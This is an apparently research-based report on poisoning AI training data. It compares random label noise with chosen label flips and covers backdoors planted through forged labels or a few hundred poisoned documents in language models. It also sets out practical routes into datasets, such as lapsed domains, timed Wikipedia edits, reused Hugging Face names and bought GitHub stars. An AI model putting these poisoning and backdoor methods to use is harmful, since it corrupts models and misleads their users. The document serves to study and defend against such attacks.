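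The table shows the lowest error a learner can guarantee, given plenty of data, when 5% of the examples can be tampered with. The results for examples picked at random, where only the labels can be changed, are in Diochnos, and the others are in Blanc.

| What the adversary chooses | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| Labels, at random places | close to 0% | close to 0% |
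| Whole examples, at random places | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Labels and places | 10% | 5% |
| Whole examples and places | 10% | 7.5% |

Blanc also found that the 7.5% in the last row drops to 5% if the learner has a sample of items that nobody has tampered with, even if the sample is unlabeled. Such a sample shows how common each kind of item really is, so it limits how far an adversary can distort the mixture.

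These figures allow the learner unlimited computing time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, 2025) studied learners that have to be fast. If a method must work for every possible mixture of items, letting an adversary choose which examples to replace adds only a moderate amount of error, roughly η, to what replacing examples at random places (malicious noise) already causes. If the method can specialise in one known mixture, the gap between the two kinds of noise can be arbitrarily large. For any factor r, they constructed a task that a fast method can learn despite malicious noise at some rate η, while no fast method gets even 51% of answers right when the adversary chooses the places at a rate of η/r. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, and the tasks are artificial, so ordinary filtering problems may not have such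 a gap.

Diochnos describes an attack that uses only false labels. Each item is a list of yes/no features, and its true label depends only on how many of them are "yes". Items with the same count form a group. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels, which gives each group its majority label. The adversary chooses groups that together make up at least ε of the data and flips slightly more than half the labels in each. The learned rule is then wrong about all of those groups, so its error is at least ε, although the adversary has changed only a little over ε/2 of all labels.

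With a permitted error of 10% and about 1,600 features, the attack can succeed with a budget of 6% of the labels. It needs many features so that no single group is too big for the budget. With enough data, the same learner could handle random errors in 49% of the labels. More data does not prevent the attack, because the budget is a share of the sample and grows with it.

### Ten labels among a thousand

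The difference is easiest to see in a very small dataset. Take 1,000 labelled items, ten of which belong to a rare group with the same true label, and a learner that gives each group its majority label. If every label flips at random with probability 10%, about 100 labels will be wrong. To reverse the rare group's majority, at least six of them have to fall among its ten items. The probability is

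Σ (10 choose k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k), for k from 6 to 10,

which comes to about 0.015%, or one in 6,800. An adversary who can choose the places needs exactly six flips, 0.6% of all labels, and always succeeds.

An adversary who may only flip labels at a random 10% of places has the same 0.015% chance of success, because at least six of the rare group's ten items must first become open to tampering. But an adversary who may replace whole examples at a random 10% of places will almost certainly succeed, because they get about 100 replacements, and eleven forged copies of items from the rare group would outvote all ten honest ones.

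Random noise can still harm rare groups. At a rate of 40%, it has about a 17% chance of reversing the majority label in a group of ten. In a group of three, the chance is 2.8% even at a rate of 10%. A dataset with 10,000 groups of ten would probably lose one or two of them to 10% noise, but these would be random, and a larger sample would usually correct them. The number of flips an adversary needs rises only in proportion to the size of the group, so a group of 100 would take 51.

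The overall error rate would not reveal the attack. After the six flips, the rule that is wrong about the rare group disagrees with only four labels, while the correct rule disagrees with six. A developer who estimated the noise from the lowest disagreement would get 0.4%, which is below the true share of false labels and far below the error rates of many respectable datasets. The learned rule would also be right about 99% of items and so meet a permitted error ε of 5%, because a guarantee about average error allows a rule to be wrong about every member of a group smaller than ε.

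Whether to rely on a set of labels therefore depends more on who could choose where the errors fall than on how many there are. A dataset may be usable with 10% random errors but not with 0.6% deliberately chosen ones.

### What the theorems leave out about large neural networks

Diochnos restricts his results to rules with two possible labels and does not cover methods for training deep networks on noisy labels. The theorems showing that learning can survive random label errors are the hardest to apply to neural networks. They describe a learner that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training labels, but training a neural network does not guarantee finding that rule, and a large network can memorise individual wrong labels. The theorems also assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for web pages that copy one another. When a language model predicts text,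 many continuations may be acceptable, so there is often no single correct label against which to measure an error rate.

Kearns and Li's limit is more general. It applies to every learner, including a neural network, because the proof concerns the information in the data. But it describes a worst case, in which the learner knows nothing about the rare document except its labels. A real model may have learned from thousands of similar documents. It may then label the rare one correctly despite the forged copies, or it may apply the forged label to the similar documents too. The limit also assumes that the data arrive as one stream, and a learner that can compare separate sources has more information.

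None of these guarantees rules out a backdoor, because they all concern average error on items drawn from the same mixture as the honest training data, and an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in that mixture. A model could then meet any error limit and still do what the attacker wants whenever the trigger appears, so we need experiments to estimate how many forged labels are needed to plant a backdoor.

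## What have experiments with deliberately forged labels shown?

Researchers have forged labels with two aims. An *untargeted* attack is meant to make a model worse in general, so researchers measure its effect by the loss of accuracy on ordinary test items. A *targeted* attack is meant to cause one particular mistake, and it works best if the model otherwise behaves normally and nobody looks closely. Researchers measure its effect by the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen test inputs on which the model makes that mistake.

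### Flips that lower accuracy in general

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels in two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They used 8,000 images from each set for training and 2,000 for testing. They trained three simple classifiers. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) add up weighted pixel values, while a random forest combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

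| Accuracy on clean test images | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
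| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

At 20%, the linear models lost between 5 and 7 points. The forest never lost more than 0.75 points, which could be chance, since a test on 2,000 images has a standard error of half a point to a point. Voting among the trees probably helps, because each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, so a wrong label affects only some of them.

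Khan and Abusaqer call this an attack, but they picked the images at random and gave each one a random wrong label. In effect they measured label noise, and the results were mild, as one would expect from the theory of random errors. They also tried a real attack, stamping a white square on some training images and labelling them all as one fixed class. With 5% of the training images changed, the models assigned between 96.7% and 100% of test images from other classes to that class when the square was added. The random forest, which random flips had barely affected, made this error at least 99% of the time, while its accuracy on images without the square hardly changed.

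That attack altered images as well as labels. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) compared chosen label flips with the same number of random ones on MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The attacker sees the model at every stage of training and flips the labels that most damage the next update. Over six runs, chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than random ones. The attack also did more harm when the attacker had more labels to choose from. For the same total of 5%, flipping a tenth of the labels in half of the data would typically do more harm than flipping every label in a twentieth of it.

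Even so, an attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy needs to flip a lot of labels. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) trained the language model RoBERTa to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and flipped the labels that influenced it most. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered its accuracy by less than one point, from 91.1% to 90.3%. Accuracy fell to 86.1% with 25% flipped and 77.2% with 40%.

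### Forty-eight trucks

Targeted flips can require far fewer forged labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a neural network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme then relabelled 48 of the training trucks as cars, or 0.5% of the dataset. Over three training runs, the network classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, compared with almost none before the relabelling. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after.

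Overall accuracy could not have fallen far, because trucks are rare. Let β_c be the share of test items that belong to class c, and a_c the model's accuracy on that class. Overall accuracy is then

A = Σ β_c a_c.

If an attack lowers the accuracy on one class t from a_t to a_t′ and doesn't change the accuracy on the others, overall accuracy A falls by β_t(a_t − a_t′). This is at most β_t, because a_t − a_t′ can't exceed 1. Even if the network misclassified every truck, a developer who watched only overall accuracy would see a drop of at most 2.7 points. Dahme presents this bound as valid for any attack method, but it assumes that accuracy on the other classes doesn't change. False labels that also made the network worse at recognizing cars could lower overall accuracy by far more.

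The training data contained about 182 trucks, so the 48 flips changed 26% of the truck labels. A 1% limit on wrong labels across the whole dataset would have allowed the attack, but the same limit within each class would have ruled it out.

The unchanged accuracy is within the bound, but the attack should have lowered it. After the attack, the network recognised at most 4.3% of trucks. If the clean network had recognised trucks as well as it recognised vehicles in general, accuracy would have fallen by 2.7% × (87.6% − 4.3%), or about 2.3 points. For the fall to stay below 0.1 points with nothing else changing, the clean network could have recognised no more than about 8% of trucks.

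Another possibility is that the network answered "car" more readily and so got more cars right as well. Cars are so common that a gain of 2.7 points on them would cancel the loss on trucks. Dahme does not give the clean network's accuracy for each class, which would show whether this happened. Dahme also lists 192 relabelled trucks for the largest attack, ten more than the training data contained, so the result for that attack is in doubt too.

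The collapse is surprising because 134 trucks kept their correct labels. Suppose an ideal classifier assigns probability p to a recording being a truck. If 26% of truck labels are randomly changed to "car", that probability drops to 0.74p, and the classifier's prediction changes only if 0.74p is below one half, so p must have been below about 68%. Either the network trained on clean labels was unsure about nearly every truck, or a small network trained on so few examples didn't behave like an ideal classifier. Dahme suggests that too few correctly labelled trucks remained for the network to learn a coherent pattern for them. Repeating the experiment on a larger dataset would be useful.

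A developer who checked accuracy for each class would have noticed the missing trucks at once, as long as the labels in the test set were right. Dahme recommends that check, along with signed label files.

### A backdoor made only of false labels

A backdoor can escape even a class-by-class check, because ordinary test items don't contain the trigger. Most backdoor attacks put the trigger into some of the training items, as Khan and Abusaqer did with their white square. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that an attacker can create a backdoor by changing only the labels of training images. Their attack, FLIP, uses an optimisation procedure to select the label changes.

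In the main experiment, the attacker wants a network trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to classify a truck as a deer whenever the picture contains the trigger. The table gives averages over ten runs for three triggers: a faint wave pattern over the whole image, small patches in the four corners, and three altered pixels.

| Labels changed | Accuracy, wave trigger | Attack success, wave | Attack success, corners | Attack success, pixels |
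|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.1% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With the corner patches, 300 false labels were enough for 95% success and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The pixel trigger mostly failed. Success also varied with the network and the dataset. Flipping 1,500 labels gave 69.5% success with a different network on CIFAR-10, 95.2% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 57.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has two hundred.

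The attack's success depended mostly on which labels were flipped. When Jha and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen trucks as deer, they needed about ten times as many flips to plant the backdoor, and accuracy dropped sharply. Picking the trucks that most resembled the trigger, pixel by pixel, worked no better than picking at random.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with the wave trigger. With 1,500 labels changed, the backdoor worked on 99.7% of triggered trucks over three runs, and accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 92.6% for clean labels. For trucks they used the false labels that Jha and colleagues had released, so this result confirms the effect of training on those labels more than the method for choosing them. But they also generated new labels for three other pairs of classes, where success rates ranged from 94.4% to 99.4%.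 Some of that success is ordinary confusion, since a network trained on clean labels already classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats.

Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 false labels were on trucks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the attack changed 3% of all labels but 26% of the truck labels, the same share as in Dahme's experiment. The outcome for ordinary trucks was quite different. Misclassifying all of them would have lowered accuracy by 10 points, but accuracy fell by only about 3, so the network must still have recognised most trucks unless it had become better at recognising other classes. Forging a quarter of a class's labels doesn't always stop a network from recognising that class. Dahme's dataset was probably easier to attack because it had few trucks and a great many cars.

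### Two hundred and fifty documents

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a language model hardly depends on the amount of clean training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through their training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

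Souly and colleagues inserted these documents without forging any labels. Their experiment shows what happens once hostile text is in the training set, but not how it would get past an admission pipeline.

It also shows that admission rules stated as percentages get weaker as the corpus grows. A developer might accept a corpus if no more than 0.01% of its text is of unknown origin. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so this rule would allow about 700 of them in a corpus of 12 billion tokens and about 15,000 in one of 260 billion. To keep out 250 such documents, the developer has to set the limit as a number of documents.

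One reason more clean text doesn't dilute the poison, Souly and colleagues point out, is that larger models learn more from each example. Another is probably that the trigger phrase never occurs in the clean text, so nothing there contradicts what the poisoned documents teach. Clean text can still weaken a backdoor. In another experiment, the team gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training on clean text alone. The attack success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

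The pattern also held in *fine-tuning*, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a language model into an assistant. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, whatever the amount of clean data.

Flipped labels are likely to have less effect when many correct labels contradict them. If Dahme's training set had contained 18,200 trucks instead of 182, the 48 flips would have been one truck label in 380 and probably would have changed little.

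### Forged preferences

Developers also train language models on *preference labels*, each recording which of two answers a person liked better. Swapping the two answers flips the label. A widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to make the answer labelled as preferred more likely relative to the other.

Random flips in preference labels do gradual damage, as they do with image labels. In one test in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), judges preferred a model's answers after DPO to its answers before DPO 85.4% of the time with the original labels, 80.4% with a fifth of the labels flipped and 69.8% with two fifths flipped. The rates fell less with a version of DPO designed to tolerate noise, at 88.2%, 88.2% and 81.6%.

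*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to labels that look unreliable. The method caught under a third of the random flips, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct. Yet when 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels were flipped, judges still preferred the resulting model in 53% to 55% of comparisons with a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. Developers can apparently tolerate many random errors in preference data.

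Flipping chosen labels can steer a model towards a particular result. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, took 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and flipped seven of them, or 14%. They used a simplified model that scores each answer with a linear formula. The forged labels moved the model 0.224 away from the clean one and to within 0.012 of the attacker's target, on a measure of how far two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers. However, they knew the target was reachable because they had built it from a known set of seven flips.

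There may be no set of label flips that reaches an arbitrary target. In this simplified setting, a flip changes the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. If one flip can change the gradient by at most B, and the target requires a total change of G, the attacker needs at least G/B flips. Yang and colleagues also prove that if the possible changes are weak and point in many different directions, no choice of flips within a given limit will reach the target.

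This is why a fixed number of flips would not be enough in general. G is a sum over all the honest comparisons, each of which pulls the model away from the target, so for a given target it grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result by Nika and colleagues for attackers who add new comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. An attacker who has to outweigh honest data needs to forge an amount roughly proportional to it. The attackers in the study by Souly and colleagues needed only a fixed number of poisoned examples because their trigger did not appear in the honest data.

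In a later paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) flipped 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons, choosing those that could affect training most. They call this 30% rate a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do. The attack moved the simplified model 0.155 away from the clean one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between probabilities. When they deleted the 48,000 most influential comparisons before training, without checking which were false, the distance was only 0.018.

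The same deletion did much less against flips chosen to reach a specific target. In a version of DPO that also penalises large changes to the model, it reduced the distance from 0.130 to 0.118. When the attacker could flip fewer than a fifth of the labels, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. We can't calculate a ratio between the harm of chosen flips and that of random ones from these results, because the studies of steering and the studies of win rates used different models and measures.

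### Small datasets and well-informed attackers

Most of these results come from small collections. Dahme's success rates are consistent with a test set of only 39 trucks, in which each truck changes the rate by 2.6 percentage points. Khan and Abusaqer trained each classifier once per setting, with a single random seed, which may be why their linear SVM did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%.

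Many of the attackers also know more than a real one might. In the experiments of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, the attacker can see the model's parameters throughout training, which a hired annotator cannot, and can choose new flips each time. FLIP needs the training images and becomes weaker as the attacker's share of them shrinks. It depends less on knowing the network. Labels that Jha and colleagues designed for one network worked 98% of the time on a related one. But success fell to 40% when the victim trained only the last layer of a large pretrained image model on the forged labels. Developers now often start from such a model, so the lower figure may be more realistic.

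Dahme's attack requires the least knowledge. Any 48 trucks will do, so the attacker only has to recognise a truck and be able to edit the label file. However, the numbers supporting this attack are also the oddest.

Details of the trigger can greatly affect an attack's success rate. Dey and Islam tried a corner patch with 1,500 flipped labels and got a success rate of 32.4%, compared with the 99.9% that Jha and colleagues had reported. They ran the test only once and put the patch in one corner instead of four, so their result doesn't refute the original figure.

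Souly and colleagues did the largest experiments, with three runs of each main setting. But their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the behaviour they planted in pretraining was simple and easy to measure. A more complex backdoor, such as one that makes a model write subtly insecure code, might take more than 250 documents.

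## How does hostile content come to carry a trusted source label?

In the experiments on forged labels, the researchers put the false items into the training set themselves. A real attacker has to get them through the admission pipeline, and one way is to take over a source the developer already trusts. Suppose the university that published the influenza article closes the project and stops paying for its domain. An attacker then registers the domain and puts up a different page. A developer who admits pages by domain will let the new page in, and its source label will still be correct. The developer trusted the domain because the university ran it, but the label doesn't record who runs the domain.

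### Web addresses that change hands

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could get chosen content into datasets that developers actually use. Many large image datasets are only lists that pair each image's web address with a caption or class label, and users have to download the images themselves. Compilers distribute lists because storing billions of images is expensive and sharing them can raise privacy and copyright problems. The image at an address can change after the compilers have seen it, so users may download a different one. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference *split-view poisoning*.

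Domain names make such an attack cheap, because their owners only lease them and anyone can take over a lapsed lease. The new owner can't edit the list's captions but can choose which image goes with each one. In August 2022 the team looked for lapsed domains that a registrar was offering for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. For $60 a year, at July 2023 prices, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

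Older collections tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. The table uses 2023 prices, at which $1,000 would have bought somewhat smaller shares of the collections.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On lapsed domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
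| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

A new list isn't safe either. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because its compilers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some of the domains had lapsed in the meantime.

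Buying an old list's lapsed domains helps an attacker only if people still download the list. To check whether they do, the team bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They answered every request with an error message, so they poisoned nothing. They tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M, where replacing 1,000 images per target made the trained model misclassify the target image in six cases out of ten.

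Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already done this, by searching for domains that had changed both their owner and their images. In CC-3M they found one, owned by a domain reseller who had replaced the pictures with advertisements. LAION-400M was harder to search because some 175 million of its images had changed at least slightly within about five months of its release, so a changed image was no sign of an attack. They examined a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence against a large attack in 2022, but they could easily have missed one involving a thousand images.

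### Edits timed to a snapshot

Vandalism on Wikipedia usually lasts only a few minutes before an editor reverts it. But language-model developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a bad edit is present when an article is copied, it stays in the snapshot even after editors remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues call this *frontrunning*.

The attack depends on knowing when an article will be copied into the snapshot. Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so researchers could predict when it would copy a given article to within about an hour. Roughly 32% of reversions take longer than that. Using cautious assumptions about copying and reversion times, the researchers estimated that an attacker who made one bad edit to every English article would have got 6.5% of the edits into the snapshot. Across 35 other languages,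 the median estimate was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

The 6.5% is best read as a success rate per edit, not as the amount of text an attacker could realistically plant. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 altered articles into a snapshot, matching the number of documents Souly and colleagues used. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals, so few attackers would get that far. However, an attacker could keep retrying the same article or pick articles that hardly anyone watches. The estimate comes entirely from edit logs, because the team considered it unethical to make bad edits as a test.

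### What the defences cost

Compilers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image beside its address. The download program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops an attacker who takes over an address after the compilers compute the hash, but not one who already controlled it.

Requiring an exact match also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize and re-encode their pictures. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The check would therefore discard 1.8 million available images to guard against an attack that nobody has yet seen. *Perceptual hashes*, which tolerate small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a hostile image that still passes.

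Given that drawback, it's not surprising that compilers have only partly adopted the defence. After the team contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, published hashes. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But the check is optional, and so are LAION-400M's hashes. Three collections released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. Published hashes also don't help when download scripts ignore them. FaceScrub and PubFig both had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them.

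A reviewer complained that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that these protections were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. The reviewer is right that the paper exposes no flaw in hashing, but the reply matters more to a developer deciding whether to trust a list of addresses.

Developers of language models avoid part of the problem by training on stored text. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), for example, describes a general corpus drawn mainly from Common Crawl, which archives the pages themselves. Someone who buys a domain can't change pages already in the archive, but the next crawl will collect whatever they have put there. In that case, there is no earlier copy to use as the correct one.

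Carlini and colleagues suggest freezing a Wikipedia snapshot, waiting, and then applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The snapshot would be a day older, and someone would have to decide which editors to trust, since an attacker could otherwise "correct" good text. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them, unless the attacker keeps repeating the edit from new accounts. Neither measure helps against an edit that looks fine to a human reader. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged that the snapshots were vulnerable, but the paper reports no change to them.

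### Abandoned account names

Account names, like lapsed domains, can change owners, so it is wrong to assume that ownership lasts. Developers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, refer to a model by its account name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when someone deletes an account, anyone else can register its name.

The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for models that Google's Vertex AI platform still offered even though the accounts that had published them no longer existed. They registered one of those account names, uploaded their own model under the old model's name, and deployed it through Vertex AI, where their code ran. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim.

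A deleted model causes an error that somebody may notice. But owners often move a model to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. If a stranger registers the old name, the redirection ends and those programs receive the stranger's model without an error to warn anyone.

After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for orphaned models and blocking their deployment. A developer can also *pin* a model, which means requesting one exact version instead of whatever the name currently points to. Pinning has much the same effect as checking a hash, and is less of a burden here because a finished version doesn't need to change. The demonstrations involved models, but datasets on Hugging Face are also listed under account names, so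 a training script that fetches a dataset by name alone probably has the same weakness.

Abandoned names are common. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of the small applications that people host on such sites, recorded 5,069 deletions on Hugging Face in 30 days in 2025. It found nine outside websites that still displayed a deleted application whose place an attacker could take, a count it describes as a lower bound. All of this measures the opportunity for attack, not how many attackers have used it.

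### Many authors on one host

Even if a domain never changes hands, people other than its owner may write what appears there. Encyclopaedias, code archives and comment sections contain work by strangers, so a rule that admits everything from a reputable host works only if the host has one author or an editor who checks what others contribute.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) documents an attack of this kind. In May 2026 somebody uploaded a copy of OpenAI's privacy tool to Hugging Face under a similar name, with an almost identical description. The instructions told users to run a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets on Windows computers. The files were on Hugging Face, so a source label naming the host would have been accurate.

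The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers the figures almost certainly inflated, so the download count doesn't show how many victims there were. The attacker was targeting people's computers, not a training set, but an admission rule based on the host and the number of likes would have let the repository in.

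### Popularity for sale

Some developers use rules like that for program code. Users of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, can give a project a star to bookmark or recommend it. *daVinci-LLM* required at least 10 stars before admitting a project from its own crawl of GitHub. *aiXcoder-7B* (2024), which describes another code model, scored projects on their numbers of stars, recorded changes and test files. Both rules depend on stars being genuine, but stars are for sale, usually in batches of at least 50, which is five times the *daVinci-LLM* minimum.

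*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched five and a half years of GitHub activity, to December 2024, for two patterns that suggest fake stars. In the first, an account stars one project and does almost nothing else. In the second, a group of at least 50 accounts repeatedly stars the same projects within the same 30-day windows. Together, the two patterns picked out six million stars. Because fake accounts also star well-known projects as camouflage, the study kept only projects where suspected fakes made up more than half of the stars in at least one month and over a tenth of the total. This left 18,617 projects. At their peak, in July 2024, they made up 16.66% of all projects that gained 50 or more stars that month.

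Nobody can tell whether a star is fake by looking at it, so He and colleagues tested their method indirectly. It found 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, GitHub had deleted 90% of the projects it flagged, compared with 5% of a random sample. This difference makes it likely that most of the flagged projects were doing something illegitimate, although the method probably flagged a few honest ones too.

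Much of this never reaches a training set. About 84% of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days, and only about 1,800 were still online when the team checked. Just 78 are known to have reached GitHub's trending page, which suggests that a ranking based on more than the raw star count is harder to manipulate. *daVinci-LLM*'s developers also ran a separate quality filter on the code that passed the star rule. The motives He and colleagues identify are malware and self-promotion, with no sign of interest in training data. However, their method would probably miss a buyer who had that interest, because it ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, and passing a ten-star threshold takes far fewer.

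A project's owner can fake the other parts of *aiXcoder-7B*'s score without a seller or any other help, though adding the changes and test files takes some work.

### Propaganda that other sites repeat

Hostile text can also reach a trusted site through other people, who may mean no harm. The Pravda network is made up of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found links to the network among the sources of Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, found hundreds of English-language web pages that linked to the network. A developer who blocks the Pravda domains will still admit a Wikipedia article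 that repeats one of their claims. In such cases, it is wrong to assume that a respected site has checked whatever it passes on.

The network's pages have got at least part of the way into training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) audited Common Crawl and found content from Pravda and from a second network, Glassbridge, along with signs that language models had absorbed some of it. This is an attack seen in practice if the network's operators intend it as one, and DFRLab thinks they almost certainly do. A page in Common Crawl may still not reach a training set, since filters like those that Graf and colleagues simulated reject most pages.

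Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises leaked documents, obtained by Bloomberg, about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe imitations of Wikipedia, fake think tanks and reference sites designed for AI developers to scrape, and an operation aimed at Germany with over 200,000 web pages. They are evidence of what the company wanted to do, and companies that sell influence have reason to exaggerate their plans.

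Most published measurements concern chatbots that search the web while they answer, rather than training data. The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, about one in six of 3,000 answers supported or strengthened those claims. Demos also warned of false material placed on credible-looking sites so that searching chatbots will trust it. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about that year's Latvian election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate didn't rise as the election approached, and the researchers attributed the differences mainly to how the assistants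 search.

The results depend heavily on the questions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. The Index had chosen topics that the mainstream press hardly covers, where a search finds little besides those sites. ISD, by contrast, found that popular models rarely cite the Pravda network. These figures don't measure how much propaganda gets past an admission filter, because a chatbot can cite a page that was never in its training set.

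### Text labelled "human-written"

Developers pay people to write summaries, answer questions and compare answers, partly because they want data that didn't come from a model. The label "human-written" then depends on the word of the person being paid. If that person submits a chatbot's work, the label is false from the start, unlike the label on a lapsed domain. This is label forgery in the strict sense, although the forger usually wants to finish sooner, not to harm the model.

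Crowd workers started using language models for their tasks early. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers given a summarising task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model. The estimate combined keystroke records with a classifier trained to recognise synthetic text. Language models are good at summarising, and the paper doesn't claim that the rate would be as high for other tasks.

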